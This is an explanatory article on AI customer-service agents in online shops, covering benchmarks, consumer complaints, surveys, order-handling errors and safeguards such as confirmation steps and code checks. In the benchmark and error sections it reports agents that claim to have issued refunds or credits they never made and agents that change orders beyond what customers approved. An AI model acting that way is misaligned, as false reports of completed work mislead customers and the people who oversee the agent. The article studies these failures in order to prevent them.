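# AI customer-service agents in e-commerce: how they fail, what customers complain about, and what ECom-Bench and other benchmarks measure

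## How an AI agent handles a shop's customer service

An AI customer-service agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language) that talks to a shop's customers and can operate the shop's software. Online shops use these agents to answer product questions, track parcels, change or cancel orders, and deal with returns and complaints. A shop that uses an agent normally keeps some human representatives for the cases the agent cannot finish.

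An agent that can cancel an order or send a refund can also cancel the wrong order or refund too much. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks to test these agents. Each benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The benchmarks are also the best public description of how the agents operate, because researchers publish the rules and software they give the agent, while shops seldom publish theirs.

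### The parts of an agent

The language model repeatedly receives text and produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to the shop's software, for example to look up an order. The software runs the request and returns a result, which is added to the text the model receives for its next step. The model's information about the shop and the customer comes mostly from three parts of that text, which are the shop's policy, a list of tools, and the conversation so far.

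The policy is the shop's written rules on what the agent may refund, change or promise. *Mix-Ecom* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Xiamen University and the Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou, uses 82 such rules taken from real customer-service practice. Some concern tone, and others involve arithmetic. For example, shipping insurance pays at most 9 yuan towards the postage on a return, and the customer pays the rest. A shop may well not have all its rules in one document. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests policy writing by giving a developer an online retailer's case transcripts, email archives, website captures and slide decks, some of which contradict each other. The developer also has to ask the head of support about a few rules that nobody wrote down. If the developer gets a rule wrong, an agent that follows it will give customers the wrong answer.

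The agent can access the order database, which holds the shop's records of customers, products, orders and payments, only through its tools. A tool call that only fetches information is a read action, and one that changes a record or moves money is a write action. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), on which several later benchmarks build, gives the agent of an invented shop fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The tools' code enforces some of the shop's rules. For example, a refund to a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules are written only in the policy, so only the model's reading of the text can prevent a forbidden change.

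The conversation history records every message and tool result in the case and serves as the agent's working memory. The last part is a way to transfer the conversation to a human representative, which is usually another tool. This transfer is called escalation. Shops set different conditions for it. The τ-bench agent must transfer a customer if, and only if, its own tools cannot handle the request, while the Mix-ECom agent must also transfer a customer who shows strong negative emotion.

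### One return request from start to finish

In one τ-bench task, a language model plays Mei Davis, a fictional customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model is instructed to play her as sad, in debt and very brief. The shop's policy and the task's answer key (the actions and facts that the benchmark counts as correct) set out the steps the agent should take.

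After Davis states her request, the policy requires the agent to verify her identity before acting on it, using her email address or her name and zip code, even if she has already given her customer ID. The agent asks for these details and sends them to the shop's software, which returns her customer ID. It then makes one call to fetch her profile, which lists her order numbers, and another to fetch the order, with its items, prices, payment method and status. These are all read actions, so if the agent opens the wrong order, it can open a different one.

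Next the agent has to compare the request with the policy. Customers can return goods only from an order with the status "delivered", and Davis's order qualifies. But the shop permits only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. The agent should tell her this before it registers the return, because the software would then reject the exchange. Davis asks how much she would save each way. The agent looks through the pet beds and office chairs and calculates that she would save $54.04 by returning the bottle or $41.64 by making the exchanges. She chooses the return.

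Before any write action, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. It gives Davis the order number, the bottle, and the card that will receive the refund. The policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card that she already has. Davis confirms. The agent then makes its single write action, a call specifying the order, item and payment method, and the software sets the order's status to "return requested". Finally, the agent tells Davis that the shop has registered her return and that an email will explain how to send the bottle back.

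This sequence is fairly standard. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, still uses a version of the same retail policy. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automatic graders for agents, sets out nearly the same order of steps for a retailer's refund agent. It also requires the agent to refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised, and to escalate if the customer is not eligible.

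Shops differ on when the agent may change the database. Under the Mix-ECom rules for a change of mind, the agent first checks that the product carries a seven-day right of return, that no more than seven days have passed since delivery, and that the customer has not used the product. It then gives the customer the merchant's address and the postage they must pay upfront. The agent may change the order's status only after the customer reports having sent the parcel. The new status is "refunded" for a customer at membership level 3 and "returning" for anyone below it.

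### What changed from scripted chatbots

A scripted chatbot, the kind that shops ran before language models, matches the customer's words or menu choice to an answer written in advance. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real customer conversations about home appliances and furniture, reports that these systems typically handle one question at a time, lose the context, cannot call other software, and cannot process a photo or a video. One would have failed at several points with Davis's request, because she asked for two things at once, the answer depended on her order, and she made her choice only after hearing what each option was worth.

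A scripted chatbot can give the wrong prepared answer, but it cannot make up a refund rule. A language model writes each sentence anew, so it can fabricate, which means stating a fact, policy or completed action that nothing in the shop's records or rules supports. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task at an e-commerce support desk in which the agent receives a request to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but has no tool that can issue one. An agent that confirms the credit anyway has fabricated a completed action, and so has an agent that tells an angry customer that Finance now has the case when nobody sent it there.

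*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which tests agents on business records from the software company Salesforce, describes a gap between saying and doing. In its example, an agent claims to have issued a refund but never made the tool call. The reply may read exactly like one from an agent that did issue the refund, so somebody has to check the database to find out.

### Which requests need write actions

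An agent can answer questions before a purchase without write access to the shop's database. The customer asks whether a sofa fits through a door or which coupon applies, and the agent reads product pages and answers. None of Mix-ECom's 100 pre-purchase test tasks changes the database, but they still take 6.39 tool calls on average, and 70% of them include images. The main danger is a false statement about a product or a price.

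To change an order, the agent has to alter the shop's records. The τ-bench agent can cancel an order that the shop has not yet processed, or change its address, its payment method or the options of an item, such as size or colour. It can change item options only once per order. After that, it can neither change nor cancel the order, so the policy requires it to first remind the customer to list every item they want to change.

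Logistics covers everything to do with shipping, and 53.7% of the Mix-ECom logistics tasks need a write action. To answer "When will it arrive?", the agent only has to read the payment time, promised dispatch and transit time and do some arithmetic. If a customer asks for a parcel to be sent to a new address, the agent makes one change if the parcel is still in the warehouse. If the parcel is already moving, the agent has to change the address on the order, the address in the carrier's record, and the shipping status, which becomes "intercepted". If it makes only two of these three changes, the shop's records will conflict and the parcel may still go to the old address.

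After-sales complaints about missing, damaged or disappointing goods demand the most from the agent. In Mix-ECom, 70.3% of them need a write action, the average task takes 7.37 tool calls, and about three quarters come with a photo that the agent must check against the complaint. The write action can be as small as a note on the order. When a photo proves that an item was missing from the parcel, the agent promises a replacement and records this in the order notes. Without the note, the warehouse has no instruction to send the replacement.

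Of the 299 test tasks in Mix-ECom, 41.7% include a write action. Zhou and colleagues selected the tasks from 70,000 real conversations and deliberately made some harder, so a shop would need to count its own conversations to learn what share of them involve a write action.

### Resolution and containment

Shops judge a deployed agent mostly by two percentages. The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the customer's problem was solved. The containment rate is the share that ended without a human representative, whether or not the problem was solved. Containment is popular because the software logs it automatically, whereas someone has to check the outcome to measure resolution.

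The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical shop with 1,000 service conversations a week might hide the button for reaching a person.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ended with the agent | 600 | 800 |
| Problems solved among them | 480 | 560 |
| Conversations that went to a human representative | 400 | 200 |
| Problems solved among them | 360 | 180 |
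| Containment rate | 60% | 80% |
| Resolution rate | 84% | 74% |

Two hundred customers who would have reached a person now stay with the agent. It solves the problem for 80 of them, and the other 120 give up. Human representatives would have solved 180. The shop's week would still look excellent on a dashboard that shows only containment. The number of problems the agent solved by itself would also look good, rising from 480 to 560. Even a figure labeled "resolution" can therefore mislead if it leaves out the customers whom people used to help.

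Vendors also define containment differently. Neal (2026), in *How to measure AI customer service success*, writes that containment "says nothing about whether the customer got what they came for". Neal works for Ada, which sells service agents and promotes resolution as the better measure, but the arithmetic above supports the point. Helpfeel's *Containment Rate*, a guide from another vendor, defines containment as the share of interactions that the automated system fully resolves, which is close to what Ada means by resolution. Comparing two vendors' containment figures therefore requires knowing what each of them counted.

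### How widely shops use agents

Most large retailers now use AI somewhere in customer service, though surveys rarely distinguish an agent that can issue refunds from a chatbot that only gives opening hours. *Holiday retail’s AI test* (Fraser, 2026) reports that 63% of retailers use AI in customer communications; Fraser is an executive at Sinch, a messaging company, which paid for the article. TechRadar's *Over two-thirds of retailers have already partially deployed AI agents for efficiency* reports that, at the end of 2025, 70% of retailers surveyed by the software firm Fluent Commerce had agents in pilots or partial use, but only 8% had fully deployed AI across their operations.

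Agents do perform write actions in live shops, such as updating addresses and opening returns. CX Today's *Salesforce Reports Record Cyber Week as AI Agents Drive $67BN in Sales* reports Salesforce's figure that such actions rose by 70% in the week of Black Friday 2025. Salesforce sells these agents, and the figure comes without a total number of actions. In July 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions, and that customers' use of them had not measurably changed since 2022.

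Shops hope AI agents will make customers happier and lower costs. In a survey Gartner (2026) published in February, service leaders named customer satisfaction, efficiency and successful self-service as their priorities for the year, and 91% reported pressure from executives to adopt AI. By August, Gartner (2026) had also found in a survey of 199 service leaders that AI spending was up 38% while total service budgets had grown by 2%, with some of the difference coming out of labour costs. Both surveys cover service departments in general, not only retail.

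Financial returns have been slower to appear. According to Gartner's July figures, only 24% of service leaders could show a positive return across their uses of AI. Hale (2026) reports in *Nearly all retailers have now implemented AI, but many are still waiting* that retailers are split about evenly on whether their AI investments of all kinds have paid off, and that the obstacles are old systems and poor data. Both problems also affect an agent that gets its facts from the order database.

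## What customers complain about

Shops rarely publish how often their AI service agents fail, so most public evidence of failures in live shops comes from customers, through surveys and complaints to consumer bodies and regulators. Complaints describe particular cases in some detail but leave out customers who didn't complain. Surveys also reach those customers, but the questions tend to be vague about what kind of AI they dealt with.

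### Complaints in China

The China Consumers Association and its local counterparts received 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, 1.01% fewer than a year earlier. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports that after-sales service drew the most complaints, nearly 27% of the total. It also reports that the association saw a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service and other AI tools.

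These figures don't include a count of AI complaints. The association's full breakdown by type, published on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 in *2026年上半年全国消协组织共受理消费者投诉同比下降1.01%* (2026), has categories for contracts (22.94%), product quality (19.32%) and even faulty measurement (0.74%), but none for AI. The size of the increase is also unclear. In *AI客服承诺不实、人工客服接入困难 中消协回应*, a People's Daily article about the same figures, 齐 (2026) writes that such complaints have risen somewhat, which is milder than "notable increase". The AI complaints also include some about general-purpose tools, not run by shops, that gave people wrong advice on matters such as airline refunds.

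Some coverage makes AI's share of complaints look much larger than the figures show. *2026年上半年全国消协组织受理投诉情况分析显示——AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (经济日报 [Economic Daily], 2026) gives the after-sales percentage and in the next sentence lists false AI promises and unreachable human representatives as the main problems. A reader could easily conclude that AI caused most of the after-sales complaints. In the People's Daily article, the same list describes only the complaints about AI.

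China's market regulator received 6,969 complaints about "intelligent customer service" in e-commerce after-sales in 2024, up 56.3% on the year before, according to *Consumer complaints rise over AI customer service failures* (Xu, 2025). It received 4.403 million after-sales complaints in total that year, according to *90后、00后成消费维权主力,网购诉求居高不下* (2025), from the news site Huanqiu (环球网), so about one in 630 was about AI customer service. The true share for online purchases is probably higher, because a customer who argued with a chatbot over a refund may file the complaint under refunds, and because the 4.403 million include complaints about purchases in physical shops.

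Consumers' total submissions to the regulator about online shopping rose by only 4.6% in 2024, so a general increase in complaining cannot account for the 56.3% rise in complaints about chatbots. But shops were also putting chatbots in front of more customers. Without the number of conversations, nobody can tell whether the average chatbot got worse or more customers were using chatbots.

Complaint totals can also rise for reasons that have little to do with service. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre received 4,116 submissions in the first half of 2026, 50.7% more than a year earlier, and its director pointed to how quick and simple electronic filing has become.

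### Three cases

The individual cases the association released are more informative than its totals, but they give only the customer's side and do not show what software each company used.

On June 28, a customer named Zhou complained about a gaming platform in Shenzhen. He had accidentally bought a game pack for the wrong region and wanted a refund. The platform's automated replies sent him to various mini programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and service accounts, but he never reached a person who could approve or refuse the refund. The platform may have had grounds to refuse, since the mistake was his.

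A smart door lock failed and kept a woman named Wang outside her home with her family, including a baby of about six months who needed feeding. The lock made a sound when she entered the right code but did not open, and neither a key nor a power bank helped. The manufacturer's after-sales line offered only an AI, and after about 50 minutes she paid a locksmith. *中消协点名AI客服、ETC营销等5个“坑”* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 紫牛新闻, reports that the locksmith charged 100 yuan (about $15) and that Wang had already asked the company several times to service the lock. The company had a faulty product and a repair backlog before this call, and the AI-only line then kept an urgent case from reaching anyone who might have dealt with it.

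The third customer, Gong, was buying a used car through an app in April. The app's official AI representative told him that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees. He decided to buy the car because of that answer and paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan. A salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. Gong complained to the association in May and asked for his deposit back.

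### Four kinds of complaint

The association groups the AI complaints into obstacles to reaching a person, promises the business later refuses to honor, and errors by general-purpose AI. A shop can do nothing about the last group, and the first combines problems with different causes, so sorting complaints into four kinds is more useful for a shop.

| Kind of complaint | What the customer reports | Example | What the shop should look up |
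|---|---|---|---|
| No route to a human | Nobody could be reached | Wang's door lock | Whether the agent could escalate, and whether anyone was on duty |
| Wrong information | The answer was false or beside the point | A false statement about a fee | The policy or product page that the agent read |
| Unkept promise | The shop did not do what the agent said it would | Gong's used car | Whether the policy allowed the promise, and whether the agent made the tool call |
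| Loop | The same reply or the same referral kept coming back | Zhou's game pack | Repeated messages, failed tool calls and referrals |

Customers may be unable to reach a human because of a technical fault, because no staff are available, or because the shop has deliberately made it difficult. One woman in Xu's article found the queue for a human representative but lost her place because she was inactive when her turn came. The Economic Daily article describes a Beijing customer named Lian who asked for a person several times without success, then searched social media for tricks. When she tried again and said she would complain to the regulator, she reached a human representative within five seconds. According to the article, the software detects words that suggest a risk to the business and gives the customers who use them priority.

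People in the industry told the newspaper that some companies covertly use AI to wear down customers who would otherwise claim a refund. The motive is plausible, since a human representative costs about 3,000 yuan a month and an AI service can cost as little as 99. But the newspaper says it has no statistics on how many customers give up. If a shop does work this way, each customer who gives up raises its containment rate.

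Loops are easier to recognise in a transcript. In another of Xu's examples, a woman in Anhui province wanted to move her broadband service to a new home, and the telecom company's chatbot repeated prepared replies until she shouted for a human, who resolved the problem in three minutes. She could reach a person, so the fault was that the chatbot failed to interpret her request and didn't detect that its replies weren't helping. Some customers in the Economic Daily article asked for a person more than ten times and kept getting the reply that the AI understood how they felt.

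A customer can also get caught in a loop between channels, as Zhou did. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Dismantle Service Doom Loops* (2024) describes this as more common than a loop inside a chatbot or a telephone menu. It also found that few customers are truly stuck, but many others feel they were in a loop even if they eventually get a resolution. A shop that searches its logs only for endless conversations will therefore miss most of what customers call loops.

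The same statement from an agent often leads to complaints about both wrong information and an unkept promise. Gong's AI representative gave him a false price, and the company then would not sell at that price. To prevent more wrong answers, the shop has to correct what the agent reads or how the agent uses it, but someone also has to decide whether the shop will honour the promise. Businesses in the association's complaints refused to honour such promises, saying that an AI's answers do not represent the company. The association disagrees and treats whatever a business's own AI tells customers as part of the service the business provides.

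An agent can make a correct promise and still fail to keep it. For example, it may correctly offer a replacement for a missing item but leave out the order note that the warehouse needs. The customer's complaint would look much like Gong's, but the fix would be to the tool call rather than the policy.

The published figures do not show how complaints divide among the four kinds, and the most frequent kind may not deserve attention first. The woman in Anhui lost some time and patience to repetitive answers about broadband, while one missing transfer left a baby behind a locked door. A shop should record how badly each failure affected the customer as well as how often it occurs.

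### What the surveys asked

Three recent surveys are large enough to be worth examining closely: Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025); Pega's *Consumers Demand More from AI-Powered Customer Service, Says Research* (2026), with fieldwork by the polling company YouGov; and Gartner's survey of service customers (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Fieldwork | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
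|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualtrics | More than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries | Third quarter of 2025 | Nearly one in five who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit | Customer-experience software, including AI agents |
| Pega | 4,748 adults, 2,222 in the UK and 2,526 in the US, online | November 4–13, 2025 | 46% "rarely" or "never" get a successful outcome through AI | Business software, including for customer service |
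| Gartner | 3,566 business and private customers | February and March 2026 | 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience | Research and advice for companies |

Qualtrics calls its result a failure rate, almost four times that of AI use in general, but customers who "saw no benefits" may still have had their problems solved. A customer could reasonably report no benefit after getting a refund through a chatbot if a person would have sent it just as quickly. The comparison with AI use in general may also be uneven, because people usually choose the AI tools they use elsewhere but often get a shop's chatbot by default when they ask for help.

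The Pega figure of 46% is a share of people, not conversations, so it doesn't measure how often AI fails. A person who has tried AI service twice counts as much as one who uses it every week. Compare the Cloud's *UK Consumers Demand More from AI-Powered Customer Service* gives the British result as 50%. Since the survey gives the two countries equal weight, the American figure must be around 42%. The article reports the British result for outcomes "through AI-powered interactions only", so a conversation that an AI began and a human representative finished would presumably not count as an AI success, even if the transfer went as it should.

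Customers' opinions of chatbots may rest on little recent experience. In Gartner's survey, 49% of respondents would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7%, or about 250 people, had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. Only 27% said they would give a chatbot another chance after a bad experience, though people do not predict their own behaviour especially well. If that figure is even roughly right, many customers who have a bad experience with a shop's agent will not try an improved version.

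The surveys, like the complaints, show that customers want to be able to reach a person. In the Gartner survey, 87% considered the option of a human representative essential when a company uses generative AI for service (Gartner, 2026). Half of the consumers in the Qualtrics survey worried that AI would keep them from reaching a person, and 53% worried about misuse of their personal data. Data misuse rarely comes up in the Chinese complaints, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because customers can't easily detect it.

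### Sponsors, old chatbots and human service

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy. Pega's press release quotes Pega director Simon Thorpe advising businesses to move past "simple chatbots" and deploy predictable AI agents, which Pega offers. ConsumerAffairs' *Customer service AI bots not ready for prime time, survey suggests* describes a survey of just over 600 US consumers that found frustration rising despite faster automated replies. Its sponsor, Glance, sells software for guiding customers through a website and recommends AI with human support. Sponsors choose the questions and the headline, though that doesn't make the answers false, and YouGov is an established pollster. Gartner has less to gain from any particular product and also found dissatisfaction, so I don't think marketing alone explains it.

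A bigger problem is that these figures, like the surveys of how many shops use AI, do not separate old chatbots from new agents. The regulator's count of "intelligent customer service" dates from 2024. The survey questions refer to "AI-powered interactions" or a "chatbot or digital assistant", and customers usually cannot tell whether a language model or a script is replying. The Anhui chatbot gave prepared replies, so it was probably scripted. Dead ends and repetition may therefore be more common in these complaints than they would be with a current agent. False promises could become more common as shops replace scripts with language models, which can make things up.

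The figures also lack a fair comparison with human service. In the Pega survey, 77% of respondents said that they "always" or "often" get better outcomes when dealing only with a human, but they were comparing from memory and may take different problems to humans than to AI. Human agents can also be hard to reach. A telecom representative named Jiang told Xu that she typically handles five customers at once and that the hotlines are often overloaded. A count of AI complaints would not include the bad experience of a customer who waits an hour for her.

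### Satisfied customers

Complaints to regulators are one-sided because customers have little reason to write in about a parcel query that went well. Collections of reader stories are even more so. *Artificial Incompetence*, published by the British complaints site Resolver, includes a man named Adrian who dealt with several companies on behalf of a late cousin and found none of their virtual assistants useful. His account is believable, but people with nothing to complain about were unlikely to answer the site's call for stories.

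Surveys find about as many satisfied customers as dissatisfied ones. Half of Gartner's respondents find service interactions easier when companies use generative AI. In a January 2026 survey in Poland by the payments company Adyen, more than a third of people had used AI assistants in the past year, and 51% of those users rated the AI tools in shops positively. Mielnik (2026), in *Przychodzi klient na stronę, a tam czatbot AI. I rzadko wychodzi zadowolony*, contrasts this with a finding from the loyalty programme Payback that 59% of respondents had abandoned a purchase because the service system, such as a chatbot, could not solve a problem or answer a question. The two results are compatible, because one bad experience is enough to put a person in the 59%. Even Qualtrics' failure figure implies that roughly four in five users of AI service saw some benefit.

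Many customers are willing to use AI. Among those who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them. In their latest service contact, Gartner's respondents were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot, and the use of outside tools for service had nearly doubled in a year. An outside tool normally cannot see the order or issue a refund, so customers still have to contact the shop for that. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI service what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human representative.

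### Reading a shop's own complaints

Unlike the regulators and pollsters, a shop knows how many conversations it handled in total. It should divide complaints by conversations separately for each type of request. The figures below, for a hypothetical shop over one year, show why.

| Type of request | Who handled it | Conversations | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | Agent | 100,000 | 200 | 2 |
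| Delivery questions | Human representatives | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Damaged goods | Agent | 10,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Damaged goods | Human representatives | 30,000 | 600 | 20 |
| Both types | Agent | 110,000 | 600 | 5.5 |
| Both types | Human representatives | 40,000 | 610 | 15.3 |

On each type of request, the agent draws complaints at twice the rate of the human representatives. Its overall complaint rate is still just over a third of theirs, because it handles mostly easy questions and they get most of the damaged goods. Damaged goods are the place for the shop to start, since they make up 9% of the agent's conversations and two thirds of its complaints.

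Even these rates leave out most of the unhappy customers. In the Qualtrics survey, only 29% of consumers told the company after a bad experience, down 7.5 points since 2021, and 30% told nobody. If the same share held for this shop, the agent's 600 complaints would represent about 2,000 bad experiences. Customers also said that nearly half of their bad experiences led them to spend less. The shop could learn some of what the silent customers experienced by reading a random sample of conversations that drew no complaint and checking whether the problem was solved.

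Customers won't report some failures, even if they are willing to complain. A customer who is refunded too much has no reason to object, and one whose address the agent changed on the wrong order may not notice until the parcel fails to arrive. In the three Chinese cases, the problem was something the AI said or could not do, rather than an incorrect change to an order.

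## Wrong and incomplete actions on orders

An agent can mishandle an order by changing it in a way that the customer did not request or the policy does not allow, or by failing to make a change that it should have made. Benchmark runs reveal these errors better than complaints do, because researchers can compare each of the agent's tool calls with the correct one.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 159 runs by Doubao-1.5-Pro, a 2025 language model from the Chinese company ByteDance, on ECom-Bench (53 tasks, three attempts each). They sorted the errors into wrong arguments, wrong decisions and partly resolved requests.

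### The types of error and their traces in the log

An argument is a value the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as an amount or a date. In a wrong-argument error, the agent chooses the right tool and the right order but gets another value wrong. For example, a customer asks for installation on Thursday and the agent books Tuesday. The call appears in the log as successful, but one value contradicts what the customer wrote. If the value is impossible, such as a date in the past, the software may return an error and the agent can try again.

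In a wrong decision, the agent calls the wrong tool or uses the right tool on the wrong thing. A wrong order number counts as a wrong decision, although it is technically an argument too. Doubao-1.5-Pro made this type of error most often. When a conversation involved several orders or products, the model tended to confuse them. The log again shows a successful call, but the order or operation doesn't match the request. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a retail run in which the customer confirmed the cancellation of a hose and the agent cancelled the whole order.

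An agent partly resolves a case when it registers a return but never sends the refund, or completes only some of several requests. In a failed conversation that Wang and colleagues published, a customer wanted a refund after a price drop, an installation on Thursday and an invoice. The agent reported a refund of 301.35 yuan, then said it could find neither the installation service for the product nor the order to invoice, although it had just reported a refund on the same purchase. The simulated customer contributed to the failure by giving the order number 1234567890, which looks invented. The log of such a conversation has fewer write actions than the customer had requests.

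This type also includes agents that tell a customer they have issued a refund when they haven't. The log shows no refund call before the closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 4,029 retail runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 47% of the 895 failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs, the agent ended by claiming success. The paper identified these cases from the failed score and the wording of the last message, so they probably also include agents that made a tool call, but the wrong one.

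Newer models still make these errors. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks from November, reports that its best system failed 101 of 420 tasks. Of the database failures, 60% involved the wrong record or a wrong value, 28% a missing write, and 11% redundant or duplicate writes. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace, OpenAI's GPT-6 models stood out for stopping to ask questions instead. This counts as a failure in a benchmark that expects a model to finish alone, but an unnecessary question does a shop much less harm than a wrong refund.

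A shop can't find most of these errors by searching its logs for error messages. Using only rules that look for warnings and errors in each step's output, Phan and colleagues flagged 9 of 29 failed retail runs. The other 20 each contained a mistake that showed only when someone compared the agent's tool calls with the conversation.

### A return from the wrong order

A hypothetical customer, Ana, has two delivered orders. Order 4417 contains a blue desk lamp for $48 and a pack of bulbs for $12, which she paid for by card. Order 4392 contains a grey desk lamp for $62, which she paid for with a gift card. She writes that she wants to return "the lamp that came on Monday" and get her money back. The shop has separate tools for returns and refunds, and its policy allows the refund as soon as the agent has registered the return.

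The correct sequence is:

1. Read: find Ana's customer record from her email address.
2. Read: list her orders.
3. Read: open both orders with lamps and compare the delivery dates. Only order 4417 arrived on Monday.
4. Message: ask Ana to confirm the return of the blue lamp from order 4417 and a refund of $48 to her card.
5. Write: after her yes, register the return of one blue lamp.
6. Write: refund $48 to the card.
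7. Read: open order 4417 again and check that it shows the return and the refund.
8. Message: tell Ana the result and how to send the lamp back.

| Error | What the agent does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | Refunds $60, the total of order 4417 | The shop loses $12, and Ana has little reason to report it |
| Wrong decision (order) | Registers the return and the refund on order 4392 | Ana gets $62 on a gift card instead of $48 on her card, and the warehouse expects a grey lamp |
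| Wrong decision (tool) | Registers an exchange | The shop sends another lamp, and Ana gets no money |
| Partly resolved | Registers the return but makes no refund call | Ana sends the lamp back, is still $48 short and has to contact the shop again |
| Partly resolved (no call) | Says that both are done | Ana waits for a refund that nobody has started, and the return period may run out |

The wrong order is probably the most expensive of these to fix. A human representative has to cancel the return, recover a gift card balance that Ana may already have spent, register the correct return and warn the warehouse. The log might also show the cause, that the agent opened one order with a lamp in it and didn't look at the other. Skipping a lookup in step 3 can lead an agent to return the wrong lamp even if it does every later step correctly.

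### Why write actions matter more than read actions

In *SABER*, an Amazon study, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much mistakes in write and read actions affect an agent's chance of success. They compared each τ-bench run with a successful run of the same task and counted the extra or missing actions, separately for writes and reads. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each extra or missing action changed the odds of success. The retail estimates use 345 to 690 runs per model, and the airline estimates use 297.

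| Model and domain | Cut in the odds of success per surplus or missing write | Per surplus or missing read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |

The paper's abstract swaps the retail and airline figures, so its table is the safer source to quote. For an agent with a 75% chance of completing a retail task (odds of 3 to 1), one extra or missing write lowers that chance to about 51% at GPT-5's rate and about 19% at Claude Sonnet 4's. One extra or missing read leaves it at 73% or higher for all three models.

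Part of this gap comes from τ-bench's scoring, which compares the final database with the expected one. An extra refund will normally fail the task, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. The regression also counts only the number of calls, not their contents. An agent that returns Ana's grey lamp fails the task but makes the right number of writes, so the method records no deviation. An agent that opens order 4392 instead of 4417 also makes the right number of reads. The study therefore shows that extra lookups do little harm, but not that looking up the wrong order is harmless.

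Its most useful finding for a shop may be that write actions made up only 14–18% of the agents' steps. A shop can therefore check every write action without checking the rest of the conversation.

### Safeguards before the write

The simplest safeguard is to withhold tools and values that the agent doesn't need. An agent that only answers delivery questions, for example, needs no refund tool. For an agent that handles returns, the shop's software can take the customer ID from the logged-in session so that the model never has to supply it. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small open models on τ-bench and found that most rule violations in the better-performing agents involved invented customer IDs, which let the agents skip the identity check. Tools can also be too broad. The customer with the hose needed a tool that cancels one item. Narrow permissions send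 some legitimate requests to human representatives, and they can't stop the agent from refunding the wrong order within Ana's own account.

The next safeguard is customer confirmation before each write, which τ-bench already requires but relies on the model to request. In SABER, an auxiliary model intercepts each write, describes it in plain language and asks the customer to confirm. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just before the write and trims old parts of the conversation. On the original retail tasks, success rose from 64.3% to 71.6% for Qwen3-Thinking and from 73.3% to 78.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, but fell from 77.1% to 76.5% for GPT-5. On a corrected version of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

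A shop may also not need all of SABER. On the corrected retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking scored 66.9% without SABER, 80.5% with confirmation, 80.8% with the reminder and 77.7% with both. All three SABER versions included trimming. A language model played the customer, and it presumably read each confirmation more carefully than a person on a phone would.

Confirmation requires an extra message from the customer for each write, and it catches only errors that the customer notices and wants to correct. Ana would probably object to a gift card refund, but perhaps not to an extra $12. In the hose case, the customer agreed to one thing and the agent did another. The shop's software can prevent this by writing the confirmation text from the pending call. The customer would then have seen a request to cancel the entire order, with every item listed. The software should send exactly the call that the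 customer approved, and ask again if the agent changes any value.

Ordinary code can enforce many rules without a language model. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 such checks for retail. Before the agent changes a record, the code checks, for example, that the order belongs to the customer, that a returned order has the status "delivered", and that the refund goes to a payment method found in the records. If a check fails, the code blocks the change and tells the agent which rule it broke. The system also keeps an organised list of the records the agent has looked up, so the agent doesn't have to search the conversation for them.

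The list and the checks together raised the success rate on retail tasks from 57.5% to 70.6% for the model Kimi K2.5 and from 33.6% to 58.1% for MiniMax M2.5. On telecom tasks, however, Kimi K2.5's success rate fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. A developer also has to write and test the checks, and update them when the policy changes.

Code can also check whether an order number and an item belong together. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied a similar problem in agents that edit computer files. When edits gave only line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of them damaged the file without causing an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace failed with an error instead, so the agent could try again. A shop could similarly require the agent to include the product name and price in every tool call for a return, and reject the call if they don't match the order.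 This would catch a call that paired the blue lamp with order 4392, but not one in which the agent had chosen the grey lamp by mistake and given the correct details for it.

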